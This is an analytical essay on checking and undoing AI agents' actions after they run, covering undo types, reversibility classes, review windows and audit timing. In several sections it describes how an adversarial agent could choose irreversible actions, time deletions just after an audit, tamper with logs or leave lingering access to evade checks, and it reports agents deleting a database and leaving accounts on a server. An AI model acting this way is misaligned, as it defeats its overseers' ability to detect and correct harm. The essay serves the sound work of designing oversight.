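# Whether checking and undoing an AI agent's actions afterwards is safe when the agent works against the check

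## Acting first and checking afterwards

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions. Most current agents consist of a large language model (LLM), which produces text and code, and a set of tools that use this output to take actions such as running a program, editing a file, sending a message or placing an order. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents by their tools alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines them more narrowly, as systems that also make plans, adapt over several steps with uncertain outcomes, and work "with little to no human oversight".

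People can supervise such a system before or after it acts. Under blocking review, an action takes effect only once a person or a program has approved it. Under act-then-verify, the action takes effect first. A validator (a person, a program or another model) examines the results later, a step called post-execution validation. If the validator finds harm, someone applies an undo, meaning any step that removes the action's effects. Some undos restore an earlier state from a saved copy, called a checkpoint. Others use compensation, a new action that offsets the old one without erasing it, as a refund offsets a charge.

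Blocking review, in which each action waits for approval, is the more obvious choice, but people tire of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of those requests. The company blames approval fatigue, though attentive users would also accept most requests from an agent that mostly proposes sensible things. Anthropic's usage data fit a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. Over roughly the same range of experience, the share of turns in which they interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*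 (2024) also calls it impractical for trusted humans to review every action of a deployed system.

Current products mix the two designs. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can edit files inside the project directory without a prior check, because version control (software that keeps earlier versions of files) lets the user review the edits afterwards. An automatic classifier checks shell commands and web requests before they run.

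### The case for checking results

*GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, April 2024) made the general argument for act-then-verify. GoEx, short for Gorilla Execution Engine, is an open-source runtime, a program that sits between a language model and outside services and carries out the model's actions. In the paper's running example, a user asks an AI personal assistant with access to their email to send an important message to their boss, and it sends a sensitive message to the wrong person instead.

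The argument starts from the claim that people can judge an outcome more easily than they can judge code. Someone approving code before it runs has to read it and work out what it would do, which is notoriously hard, while someone who sees the outcome only has to compare it with what they wanted. Patil and colleagues compare this to baking, where tasting the cake is probably a better test than checking the recipe. They call checking beforehand "pre-facto validation" and checking afterwards "post-facto validation", and a human remains the final judge in both.

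Letting unexamined actions run is risky, so the second step is a way to undo them. Where the runtime has full access, as with a file system or a database, it can keep earlier versions and return to them. Other systems need a workaround. For example, a mail service may offer no way to recover a deleted message, but the runtime can save a local copy before deleting it. Storing every intermediate state uses memory and computation, so Patil and colleagues suggest grouping actions and saving state only between groups. They also want users to be able to require atomicity, which means that either every operation in a task succeeds or the system returns to its state before the first one.

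When an action can't be undone, damage confinement can limit the worst it can do by restricting access, amount or scope. The limits depend on what the user is willing to lose. Someone may accept a pizza delivered to the wrong address but refuse to give the model access to their bank account. GoEx implements a crude version of this by searching the user's request for the name of a service and providing credentials for that service only. It then runs the action inside a container, an isolated environment with restricted access to the rest of the machine.

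The email example fits this argument poorly, because checking the recipient before pressing "Send" is easy and, as Patil and colleagues themselves write, sending an email "isn't really reversible". A misdirected message therefore has to be handled by damage confinement, and they propose letting the model read mail but not send it. This prevents the mistake, but it also prevents the model from doing what the user asked. The argument is much stronger for a long script that rearranges files, where the code is hard to read, the result is easy to inspect, and an old version is saved on the disk. Patil and colleagues concede that for an audit report, it might be preferable to check the process rather than the result.

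### What GoEx assumes about the model

Patil and colleagues call the model untrusted, so GoEx keeps the user's passwords and access keys in a local store and releases only what a task needs. But their reasons for distrust are mostly about reliability. Models hallucinate, their outputs vary from run to run, nobody can test them exhaustively, and an outside company may host them. Patil and colleagues also cite work on attackers who hijack models. The challenges they set out to meet do not include a model that takes the later check into account when choosing its actions.

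To undo calls to web services, GoEx keeps a table that pairs each action with its reverse. If the table has no entry, GoEx has the model write the reverse call, then records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a successful reversal; their philosophy is to let the model "be wrong at most once". This allows one error for each new kind of call, so an agent that keeps encountering new services has more chances to be wrong.

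For databases and files, GoEx also tests the undo. The model writes the action, the undo and the test material, which is a stripped-down copy of the database or test code for a directory of files. GoEx runs all of it in a container, checks whether the undo restores the starting state and, for databases, sends the outcome to the user for final confirmation. This is sensible if the model is merely fallible, since the test will often reveal a mistake in the undo. Even then, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that a validator can share the actor's blind spots when both use the same model, context and objective. If the model is trying to make the undo fail, passing the test is no evidence that the undo works, because the model also wrote the test material. A user who sees a pass therefore has no independent reason to believe it.

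GoEx does offer stricter modes. Developers can fill in the table of reverse calls themselves and restrict the model to calls from that list. GoEx can also use the version-control program Git for files and transactions for databases. A transaction is a group of changes that the database either completes as a whole or discards, and GoEx can leave it open until the user decides. Patil and colleagues say that leaving the transaction open gives guarantees that a model-written undo cannot, but reduces performance. This mode may not count as acting first, because a change inside an open transaction is closer to a held effect, an action that a system prepares and records but releases only after a delay or a check.

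Later systems differ in whether they leave recovery to models or agents. *POLAR* (2026) describes two that do, SagaLLM and STRATUS. SagaLLM generates compensating actions when it builds a workflow, and STRATUS has an "Undo Agent" that keeps the stack of executed actions and reverts them. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) instead runs reversible changes on a shadow copy of the state and holds outward-facing actions in an outbox until validation.

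### Honest errors and adversarial agents

Whether it matters who writes the undo procedure depends on why the agent does harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), separates mistakes from misalignment. In a mistake, the system does not know that harm will follow. In the paper's example, an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, a risk the paper summarizes as "The AI is an adversary". Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well against AI mistakes as against human ones, but they do not extend that expectation to adversaries.

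Their "knowingly" is broad enough to include learned biases and harm that the system doesn't try to hide. Checking afterwards works reasonably well when an agent does the wrong thing openly, so this question also requires distinguishing cases by whether the agent takes the check into account.

An honest error is a harmful action that the agent did not choose with the check in mind. A misaligned agent, as defined in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, has objectives that differ from those its developers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead defines misalignment by behaviour, as a propensity to act against the intentions of developers, users or society. An adversarial agent takes the check into account and acts to keep harm from being found or reversed. A scheming agent is an adversarial agent that hides its aims from its overseers so that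 it can pursue them. This is close to the usage in *Scheming in the wild* (2026), where scheming means covert misalignment.

The misdirected email can illustrate all four. The assistant makes an honest error if two contacts share a surname and it picks the wrong one. It is misaligned if it has come to value quick replies over correct delivery and openly writes to whoever answers fastest, but the user can discover this by looking at the sent folder. It is adversarial if it picks a recipient and a moment such that the user will probably notice nothing until it is too late to recall the email. It is scheming if it also presents itself as loyal to keep its access to the mailbox for a purpose of its own.

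An agent can be adversarial without any aims of its own. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection (an outsider plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads) and misalignment. Overeager actions usually count as honest errors here because the agent, though acting deliberately, is trying to help and has no interest in whether anyone can find or reverse the result. Prompt injection may or may not make an agent adversarial. It does if the outsider has planned around the check, whatever the model's own dispositions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) recommends undo tools for malfunctioning and hijacked agents together, though the two cases place quite different demands on the tools. It leaves "How could rollbacks be abused?" as an open research question.

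### Average cases and chosen cases

Security engineers have distinguished random faults from deliberate attacks for decades. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, studied the exchanges of two to five messages that computers use to identify one another. These look easy to get right, yet researchers kept finding flaws in well-known ones years after publication. They were hard to get right because an opponent could alter messages at will, and so make the system go wrong "at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, wrote that a reliable program has to survive Murphy's computer, which produces random faults, while a secure program has to survive Satan's computer, where an intelligent adversary makes things fail in the worst way at the worst time.

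For a check on an agent's actions, a little arithmetic makes the difference exact. Sort harmful actions into kinds, let $p_i$ be the share of honest errors that belong to kind $i$, and let $m_i$ be the probability that the check misses an action of that kind. Then the check misses this share of honest errors:

$$\sum_i p_i m_i$$

An adversarial agent that knows where the check is weak chooses the kind of action, and faces

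$$\max_i m_i$$

If errors come in a hundred equally common kinds, a check that misses 1% of every kind and a check that misses all of one kind but none of the others both miss 1% of honest errors. A test on past incidents would give them about the same score. But an adversarial agent can make only the kind of error that the second check never catches, so the second check misses everything while the first still misses 1%. If kinds also differ in the harm $h_i$ they do, the agent looks for the largest product of miss rate and harm, $m_i h_i$, and the gap can widen further.

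Real checks do miss some kinds of dangerous action more often than others. Anthropic tested the classifier behind auto mode on two sets of dangerous actions. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of the system, and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its user's wishes. The second figure is rough because it rests on about nine misses. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined had the same cause. The classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. This classifier checks actions before they run, but nothing suggests that the miss rates of a check on results would be more even.

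The maximum applies to an agent that knows the check's weak points, but a real agent may know them badly or not at all. Defenders can also keep the agent from learning them. If a validator inspects a random tenth of all actions and the agent cannot predict which, every action has the same one-in-ten chance of inspection. Random inspection does not prevent harm that the validator would fail to recognise or would recognise too late.

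Paul Christiano's essay *low stakes alignment* describes when average performance can be enough, even against an adversary. The situation must be low-stakes, meaning that no handful of decisions matters much by itself, because overseers can collect data and retrain the system before it does irreversible harm. Suppose one decision can change expected utility by at most $\rho$, new data can correct the system after a delay of $k$ decisions, and the system makes $T$ decisions in total. The goal is then a total utility within $O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$ of what an aligned system would achieve. Four times as many decisions only double this bound, so the average loss per decision shrinks over time.

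The key quantity is $\rho k$, the damage that a system can do before correction. Act-then-verify lowers $\rho$ by confining damage and lowers $k$ by checking more quickly. When $\rho k$ is small, an agent gains little by timing its harmful actions. When a few actions can do large or permanent harm before correction, the bound is not useful and safety depends on the weakest case. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* gives an example in which a short run of consecutive actions might be enough to copy out the weights of a model capable of developing biological weapons.

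### The safety argument in four premises

The claim that act-then-verify is safe assumes that someone will find and reverse any harm the agent does, unless the harm is small. This argument needs four premises.

1. For every harmful effect, someone can undo it or a limit bounds it.
2. Someone finds the harm while undo is still possible.
3. The validator tells harmful results from harmless ones.
4. The log, the checkpoints and the undo mechanism are out of the agent's reach.

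If the first premise fails, the harm remains even when the validator works perfectly, as when the wrong person has already read an email. Some effects are easier to reverse than others, and permanent ones seem to be rare. In Anthropic's data, Claude classified only 0.8% of actions as appearing irreversible, with an email to a customer as the example. Honest errors will therefore seldom be permanent, but an adversarial agent can choose only irreversible actions. Existing systems also rarely support undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works, and mechanisms that reverse outside effects such as payments were rarer still.

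The second premise concerns the review window, the time after an action in which its harm can still be found and undone. An email service may allow recall for only a short while, so a user who checks the next morning can recognize a mistake but can no longer recall the email. Patil and colleagues call the general problem "delayed signals", where feedback arrives late and further changes can build on the error in the meantime.

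The claim that results are easier to judge than code depends on the third premise. If that premise fails, the undo may work but nobody uses it, because the sent folder looked fine. It therefore matters whether the validator is independent of the agent, and there is little public evidence of such independence. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 papers and documents about agent systems and found clear evidence of an independent validator in 4 and of monitoring or traces in 37. They counted only what was visible from outside, so the systems may have unpublished controls, and one person did the primary coding. Still, records of what an agent did are clearly easier to find than independent judgements of it.

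The other three premises depend on the fourth. If the agent can edit the log, the validator is judging only what the agent left there, and a checkpoint is no use if the agent has deleted it. The assistant in the example has access to the mailbox its user would check to find out what it sent. By design, the premise doesn't hold in the GoEx modes where the model writes both the undo and its test. This adds little risk when the model makes an honest mistake, since a confused model has no particular reason to damage the one record that would expose it.

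The argument needs all four premises to hold for the same action, so small gaps add up. If each premise holds for 99 actions in 100, all four hold together for at least 96 in 100, and unintentional errors spread evenly over the actions would fall into a gap at most 4% of the time. An adversarial agent only has to find one action in a gap that serves its purpose. A gap therefore makes safety depend on the agent's good behaviour, which the check was supposed to make unnecessary. Harm may still not follow, since the agent may never look for the gap.

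Damage confinement is a partial exception. If a limit that the agent cannot change keeps the harm from an action tolerable, the argument doesn't depend on discovering and undoing that action. But harm can still add up if the limit applies only to each action separately. One pizza sent to the wrong address is a nuisance, but a thousand would be a serious bill, so somebody has to notice the problem before the bill gets that large. A cap on total daily spending limits each day's bill even if nobody notices the problem.

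## Which effects can be undone

The first premise requires that every harmful effect either can be undone or is kept within a limit. Software engineers use "undo" for three operations that leave the world in quite different states.

Rolling back an uncommitted database transaction is the most complete kind of undo. Until a transaction commits, the database can restore the old values from its log. Other users normally can't have acted on the new values, because the database locks the records involved. These locks are also the main drawback. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) point out in *SAGAS* that long transactions delay shorter ones that need the same records. Transactions can also deadlock, each waiting for a record that the other has locked. They cite an analysis in which deadlocks grow with the fourth power of transaction size, so a transaction that touches twice as many records would deadlock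 sixteen times as often. So a shop can't reasonably lock its stock records all afternoon while an agent works through a task.

Restoring a checkpoint also works on changes that are already permanent. But it returns a file or program to an earlier state, so it removes everything anyone has done since. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this with text files in *Can You Undo It?*. After an agent edited a file and another writer changed a different paragraph, restoring the saved copy erased the other writer's work in all four variants of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved, edited and current versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the other writer's. When both edits touched the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

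The same problem occurred in a small database. Deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had later added to it, and the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. A validator that only compares the result with the starting state would pass this undo.

The third operation is compensation, such as a refund.

### Compensating for completed steps

Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed compensation for tasks that are too long for one transaction. They split the task into a series of short transactions, $T_1$ to $T_n$, and called the series a saga. Each transaction becomes permanent as soon as it finishes, so other users can get on with their work. Each one also has a compensating transaction, $C_i$, which cancels what $T_i$ did but need not return the database to its earlier state. The system guarantees that either the whole series runs or, for some $j$ smaller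 than $n$, this sequence does:

$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_2, C_1$$

Suppose an agent books a flight ($T_1$), a hotel ($T_2$) and a rental car ($T_3$), and the car booking fails halfway. The database rolls back the unfinished car booking. The other two bookings are already committed and can't be rolled back, so the system runs $C_2$ to cancel the hotel and then $C_1$ to cancel the flight.

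Cancelling the agent's flight booking means subtracting one from the number of reserved seats. If the flight had 100 reservations before the agent's booking and three other people have booked since, the count is now 104 and should become 103. Restoring the old value of 100 would drop those three people's reservations from the count, much as restoring the old text file lost the other writer's paragraph.

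Compensation therefore protects later work better than a checkpoint does, but it leaves more of the original action's effects in place. The hotel may charge a cancellation fee. Another traveller may have found the flight full and bought a train ticket, and may still be on the train after the seat is freed. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* calls later transactions that read the changed data "dependent transactions", and its method is designed to leave their effects intact. The method guarantees that the database will be consistent, but not that it will be in the state it would have reached if the original transaction had never run.

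The compensating transaction can also fail. If its code has a bug, running it again will probably produce the same error, and the system can neither finish the saga nor cancel it. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest keeping an alternative version of the code or having a programmer repair it. They consider the delay a minor problem because a stuck saga holds no locks, so other users can keep working. But the delay may prevent someone from reversing harm. For example, a hotel's free cancellation period can end while the programmer is still looking for the bug.

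In a saga, the program must name the compensation for a step before that step becomes permanent. This rule is stricter than GoEx's treatment of unfamiliar services, but it doesn't guarantee that the compensation works.

### Effects that have left the system

All three operations act on things that the system controls. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, discusses what happens at the boundary of that control. Inside a group of cooperating programs, a message doesn't prevent recovery, because if the sender returns to a state before it sent the message, the receiver can return to a state before the message arrived. These rollbacks can spread from program to program until everything restarts from the beginning, which engineers call the domino effect, but the programs still end up consistent with one another.

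A system can't roll back the outside world. A printer can't remove ink from a page, and a cash machine can't recover money a customer has taken. This creates the output commit problem, in which a system must make sure, before releasing any output, that it can recover the state from which it sends that output, whatever fails later.

The usual solution is to save enough information before acting to recover the system's state afterwards. If a cash machine's computer crashes just after paying out $100, a good log lets it recover the state in which it has paid, and the bank debits the account correctly. The cash doesn't need to be recovered, because the payment was right and the only danger was losing track of it. Act-then-verify has to deal with payments that were wrong, and even a perfect log of what went out can't bring the money back. Elnozahy and colleagues also assume that a program fails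 by stopping. They leave out "Byzantine" failures, such as an adversarial agent, in which a faulty program keeps running and may do anything.

Disclosed data is probably the most important case for an AI agent. A sender may be able to delete an email from the recipient's mailbox, but not from the recipient's memory or from copies they have made. Payments are easier to reverse. A bank can sometimes stop a transfer before it settles. After that, the payer has to find a payee who still has the money and will return it. A publisher can withdraw a harmful code release, but computers that have already installed it keep their copies.

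When people act on a message, they cause further effects outside any mailbox. Suppose the email assistant wrongly tells a supplier that an order is cancelled, and the supplier sells the goods to someone else. The user can send a correction within the hour, and the supplier will believe it, but those goods are no longer available.

### Reversibility classes for agents

Several groups proposed in 2026 to sort an agent's actions by how far they can be reversed. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes. "Idempotent" actions, such as reading a file, change nothing (programmers usually use the word for any action that has the same effect whether done once or many times). Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Compensable actions have no inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable. For irreversible actions, no compensation exists or it costs too much.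 Zhai and colleagues prove that once an irreversible action conflicts with what the user wants, no planner can fully satisfy the user. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it means that a more capable model won't solve the problem.

Waghmare and Sufi use five classes and attach a policy to each. They also labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools.

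| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside has changed | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved state before any outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask each time | 39 |
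| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Never act without approval | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 (57%) are classed as irreversible. The irreversible share in Anthropic's usage data was far smaller, but that figure uses a different definition and is based on the actions agents took rather than the tools available.

Zhai and colleagues calculate the share of a task's tools that are idempotent or reversible, and use it to estimate the minimum number of actions whose effects can't be undone. If one tool in ten is irreversible, they would expect at least 10 of every 100 actions, on average, to have such effects. This estimate holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An adversarial agent may use only the irreversible tool, even on a task where an honest agent would never use it.

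Waghmare and Sufi's labels are drafts made with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed 150 of them, again with AI suggestions, and rated 148. Of his ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were in a higher (less reversible) class and 6 were in a lower one. His review wasn't independent, and the sample deliberately included every tool in R1 and R2, so 75 out of 148 isn't an error rate. But the differences show how much the classes depend on the rater's assumptions.

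Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi call intended delivery to an outsider irreversible. Each is right about some emails, since a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but can't undo the leak of a salary list.

File deletion is even harder to classify, because the same command can be reversible or irreversible depending on whether a copy exists. Zhai and colleagues list creating and deleting a file as a reversible pair, but deleting unique data without a backup as irreversible. Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, describes a system that saves the state before each destructive action, so that a copy exists. Fokou also notes that harm depends on context, because deleting a temporary file is different from deleting a configuration file.

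A deletion can become irreversible even when a backup exists. Suppose an agent deletes a price list at six in the evening, and at two in the morning an automatic billing program finds no list, falls back on old prices and emails 3,000 invoices. Until two o'clock, restoring the file undoes the deletion completely. After that, it brings back the file but doesn't recall the invoices. Under Waghmare and Sufi's definition, exact restoration requires that someone recorded the earlier state in full, that whoever acts can write it back without another person's help, and that no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The third requirement can fail hours after the action even if the backup is intact, as it does here when the invoices go out.

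Whether an action can be undone also depends on the setting. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari returned an empty one. None of the three restored text from a richer editor. All three restored the text when the page had saved every keystroke locally. Waghmare and Sufi automated the browsers in different ways, so the browser itself may not explain why Safari's result differed, but the other results still show that closing a tab can't be classed as always reversible or always irreversible.

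They also found an exception to their own labelling of Git commits as restorable. They had chosen that label because a standard command removes the latest commit from the branch. If a colleague has committed something since the agent did, the command removes the colleague's commit and leaves the agent's in place. A guard that first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this.

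A label that is right in most settings is useful for honest errors. But an adversarial agent can wait for a setting in which the label is wrong, so a safeguard has to classify each call in its actual setting and treat doubtful cases as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier does part of this. It puts unrecognised calls in R4, and it lowers a call's class because of a saved copy only after the copy is confirmed to exist. It can't detect whether the copy is complete or whether an outsider has seen the change.

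*POLAR* instead treats reversibility as a matter of degree. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a system for agents that operate graphical interfaces. When a user asks for a rollback, the system previews which steps it can restore and marks the effects that it can't compensate for automatically. This doesn't make anything more reversible, but it keeps users from assuming that pressing "undo" has returned a settled payment.

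### When restoring an agent causes harm

An undo can fail or remove someone else's work. Restoring the agent itself can also cause harm by making it repeat an action. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent creates a unique reference number and makes the transfer. It then crashes while confirming the receipt, and the software restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The restored agent has no record of the payment, so it pays again with a new reference number. Because the number is new, the bank treats the request as a new payment, and Bob receives $1,000.

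The reference number was supposed to prevent this, because an ordinary program that restarts will send the same request with the same number, and the bank can recognise the repeat. A language model writes the request again from scratch and may give it a different number. Small rounding differences in the hardware can change the model's output even at settings meant to make it repeatable. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank and a coding agent that ran on the model Qwen3-32B. All 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate, and none of the 10 without a restore did. This is a small test of one model, but the mechanism isn't specific to that model. The researchers also found reports of related problems, such as emails that went out twice, in all 12 agent frameworks they examined. None of the frameworks guaranteed that an outside action would happen exactly once.

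According to older work by Elnozahy and colleagues, recovery from a log assumes that the system can identify every unpredictable event, record it, and replay it exactly. An agent framework could do this by saving the model's original request and sending it again unchanged, but that only helps after a crash. When a validator restores an agent because it paid the wrong person, it does so to make the agent act differently the next time.

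Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a remedy that allows for both cases. It would sit between the agent and its tools and record every irreversible call. After a restore, a separate language model would compare each new call with the record, checking the amount and the recipient but ignoring details such as reference numbers. If the new call would do the same thing as a recorded one, ACRFence would return the recorded answer without running the call, so Bob wouldn't be paid twice. If it differs, ACRFence would block it and show what has already happened, and the call could proceed only as an explicit new branch.

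Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also bring back a single-use approval that it had already used. ACRFence would warn the agent before it tried to use the approval again, but a warning does little to stop an adversarial agent. In the experiments, services that kept their own list of used approvals rejected every reuse. This is a stronger safeguard because restoring the agent leaves the list unchanged.

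Zheng and colleagues have tested the problem but have not yet built ACRFence, their proposed remedy. They acknowledge that the model that compares calls could misjudge one or be deceived. Even if ACRFence worked perfectly, it would only prevent a second payment, and Bob would keep the first whether or not it was correct.

### Limits that bound the total

There is little evidence of how well undo works, even where it exists. *Always-On Agents* surveys 435 works, of which 269 deal with retrieving stored information and only 27 have a rollback mechanism. None of those 27 reported how often recovery succeeds after the agent's state is corrupted, or what resources it takes. These counts are estimates from a selected set of works, but the selection should have favoured rollback, because many of the searches looked specifically for work on rollback and related topics.

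When an agent's actions can't be reliably undone, the premise depends on damage confinement, which has to limit the total harm, not just the harm from each action. If a shop lets an agent issue refunds of up to $50 without approval, the agent can give away $20,000 in a day by issuing 400 refunds of $50, all within the limit. In general, if each action can do at most $c$ of harm, $n$ actions can do up to $nc$, and the agent chooses $n$.

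Suppose the shop also limits refunds to a total of $1,000 in any 24 hours. The agent then has to stop after 20 refunds of $50. If someone reviews the refunds every three days, the shop can lose at most $3,000 before a review, whichever customers the agent picks. If the limit resets at midnight instead, the worst case is $4,000, because 72 hours can include parts of four calendar days. The limit also stops an honest agent on a busy day, so the shop needs someone who can approve refunds beyond it.

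This bound holds only if the counter is right. Ten agents with separate counters can spend $10,000 a day between them, so they need a shared one. The system must also reserve the money before it pays. Otherwise, two $20 refunds made at the same time can both pass the check when only $20 is left, taking the total to $1,020. A restore must also leave the counter unchanged, or an agent returned to this morning's checkpoint could spend again what it has already spent since then.

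A limit can also fail if it leaves out the cost of undoing actions. Suppose a travel-booking agent's limit applies to the value of open bookings, and cancelling a $100 ticket costs $10. An agent that books and cancels 300 times never has more than $100 in open bookings, but it spends $3,000 on fees, even though each booking was compensable at a small, known cost. The pre-approved budget that Waghmare and Sufi suggest for compensable actions would need to include those fees, and cancelling a booking should not restore the full ticket price to the budget.

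Some harm can't be measured as a running total. A limit of ten emails a day doesn't help if the first one contains the whole customer database. For disclosure, a limit on destinations is more useful. Waghmare and Sufi's software includes a guard that, once the agent has read any data, requires approval for calls that could send data to a destination outside an approved list. They replayed recorded runs from two public tests of agents and looked at 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The guard would have required approval before that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that requires approval before every action that writes something.

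The guard caught the other 11 only because it treats retrieving a web page as a possible disclosure, since the request itself can carry data out. This added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs, for a total of 1,904 compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule. But these were recordings of one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the agents in them never faced the guard. An agent that knew about it might have chosen another route. Catching 29 out of 29 therefore shows that the guard covers the routes in those recordings, but it doesn't protect against routes missing from its list.

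## Harm that appears after the review window

A damage limit still allows harm that stays below it or that it doesn't cover. This harm remains until someone finds and undoes it. The second premise is that someone does so in time.

### The timing condition

In the earlier example, the agent deleted the price list at six in the evening, eight hours before the billing program emailed the 3,000 invoices. If the company keeps its backups for 30 days and a validator finds the deletion at nine the next morning, the company still has more than 29 days to restore the list, but the invoices went out seven hours before the validator found the deletion.

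Counting from the moment the action runs, let $H$ be the time until the first harm that no undo can remove, $D$ the time until someone finds the problem, and $U$ the time until the undo expires. Let $R$ be how long the response takes, from discovery to a finished undo. The undo is then complete at $D + R$. If that is later than $U$, there is nothing left to restore from. If it is later than $H$, the company gets its file back but some of the harm stays. A full undo therefore requires

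$$D + R < \min(H, U)$$

Here $D$ is 15 hours, $H$ is 8 hours and $U$ is 720 hours, so the condition fails because of $H$ alone.

Operators usually know $U$, because it is a setting or a provider's published policy, and they can measure $R$ in a drill. $H$ is much harder to know, because it depends on what other people and programs do with the changed data. An operator who sees "30-day backups" on a settings page may well conclude that the review window is 30 days, when it is only the eight hours until billing runs. For some actions, $H$ is practically zero. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a control point after a payment or message delivery comes too late.

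When the harm starts also matters, because some checks respond only to damage. A company that learns of billing mistakes from customer complaints can't learn of this one before the invoices go out, and by then the harm is irreversible. For such a check, $D$ is never smaller than $H$, so running it more often doesn't help. A program that compares tonight's files with yesterday's could find the missing list before two o'clock.

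### A weekly audit and a 48-hour undo

Railway, a cloud hosting company, lets customers undo a deletion for 48 hours. After an AI coding agent deleted a customer's database, Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog that this had applied only to deletions made through the dashboard, and that deletions made through the programming interface had been immediate and final. The customer at first believed the database and its backups were lost, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, but Railway recovered the data. It has since extended the 48 hours to all deletions. Before that change, $U$ was either 48 hours or zero depending on the route, and a defender has to plan for the shortest $U$ on any route the agent can use.

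Suppose a company has this 48-hour undo and audits its agent's deletions every Monday at noon. Assume that the audit identifies every harmful deletion, that the company responds immediately, and that no irreversible harm occurs within the 48 hours. An honest error is equally likely to happen at any time in the week. The audit finds it in time only if it happened in the 48 hours before the audit, so the company can reverse 2/7 of such errors, or about 29%.

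An agent that knows the timetable can delete the data on Monday afternoon. The undo expires on Wednesday afternoon, and the audit finds the deletion almost five days later, when the company can no longer reverse it. If the agent always picks its time this way, the audit never helps the company recover data.

If the company audits every $P$ hours, it can reverse a share $(U - R)/P$ of randomly timed errors, up to 100%. When an agent chooses the time of its deletions, the company can reverse all of them if $P + R < U$, but otherwise it may reverse none.

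| Audit | Response takes | Random errors undone in time | If the agent picks the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | No time | 29% | None |
| Weekly | 12 hours | 21% | None |
| Every 3 days | No time | 67% | None |
| Daily | 12 hours | 100% | All |
| Daily | 30 hours | 75% | None |

A daily audit solves the problem if the response is quick, because a deletion waits at most 24 hours for an audit, which leaves at least 24 hours to undo it. But if the auditor skips a public holiday, the wait can reach 48 hours, which leaves no time to respond. One missed audit a year barely changes the average wait, but an adversarial agent might wait for that gap to make its deletion.

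The company could also make the audits unpredictable. If an audit has a 1 in 168 chance of starting in any given hour, there is still one a week on average, and the chance that one starts within 48 hours of a deletion is about 25%, whichever hour the agent chooses. With a predictable weekly audit, the agent could reduce that chance to zero. The change lowers the chance of catching an honest error in time by a few percentage points. Audits would still come too late for about three deletions in four, so daily audits are better if the company can run them.

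### Results that become harmful later

The audit in this example detects any harmful deletion it examines. Other results look harmless at review because they have not yet caused harm. An agent can leave behind scheduled code, permission to use a system, an entry in its stored memory, or an instruction in a document that another agent will read. All of these have ordinary uses. An agent that moves a company's files to a new server needs access to both servers, and may keep that access after the job is over. A validator who compares the result with the request finds the files in the right place and approves the work.

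If someone or something uses that access three months later, the review window for the move will have long since closed. The later use may not reach a validator, because it can come from a scheduled program rather than from the agent. Forgotten accounts are a common honest mistake, so finding one doesn't necessarily mean it was left deliberately. But an adversarial agent benefits from leaving one, because the harm can then happen long after the change that made it possible.

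On 5 July 2026, OpenAI found that agents in an internal security test had left an account and scripts on a shared server. The agents had first gained control there on 26 June, nine days earlier, which is longer than the interval between weekly audits.

Harm can also build up over several actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes work in which each step could look acceptable on its own, but the whole sequence would not have been approved. A validator who sees only one day's actions may never see the whole sequence. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads everything an agent has done in a session and can pause it. This should help with a sequence that takes days if it stays within one session, but it helps less with something the agent leaves behind that acts after the session ends.

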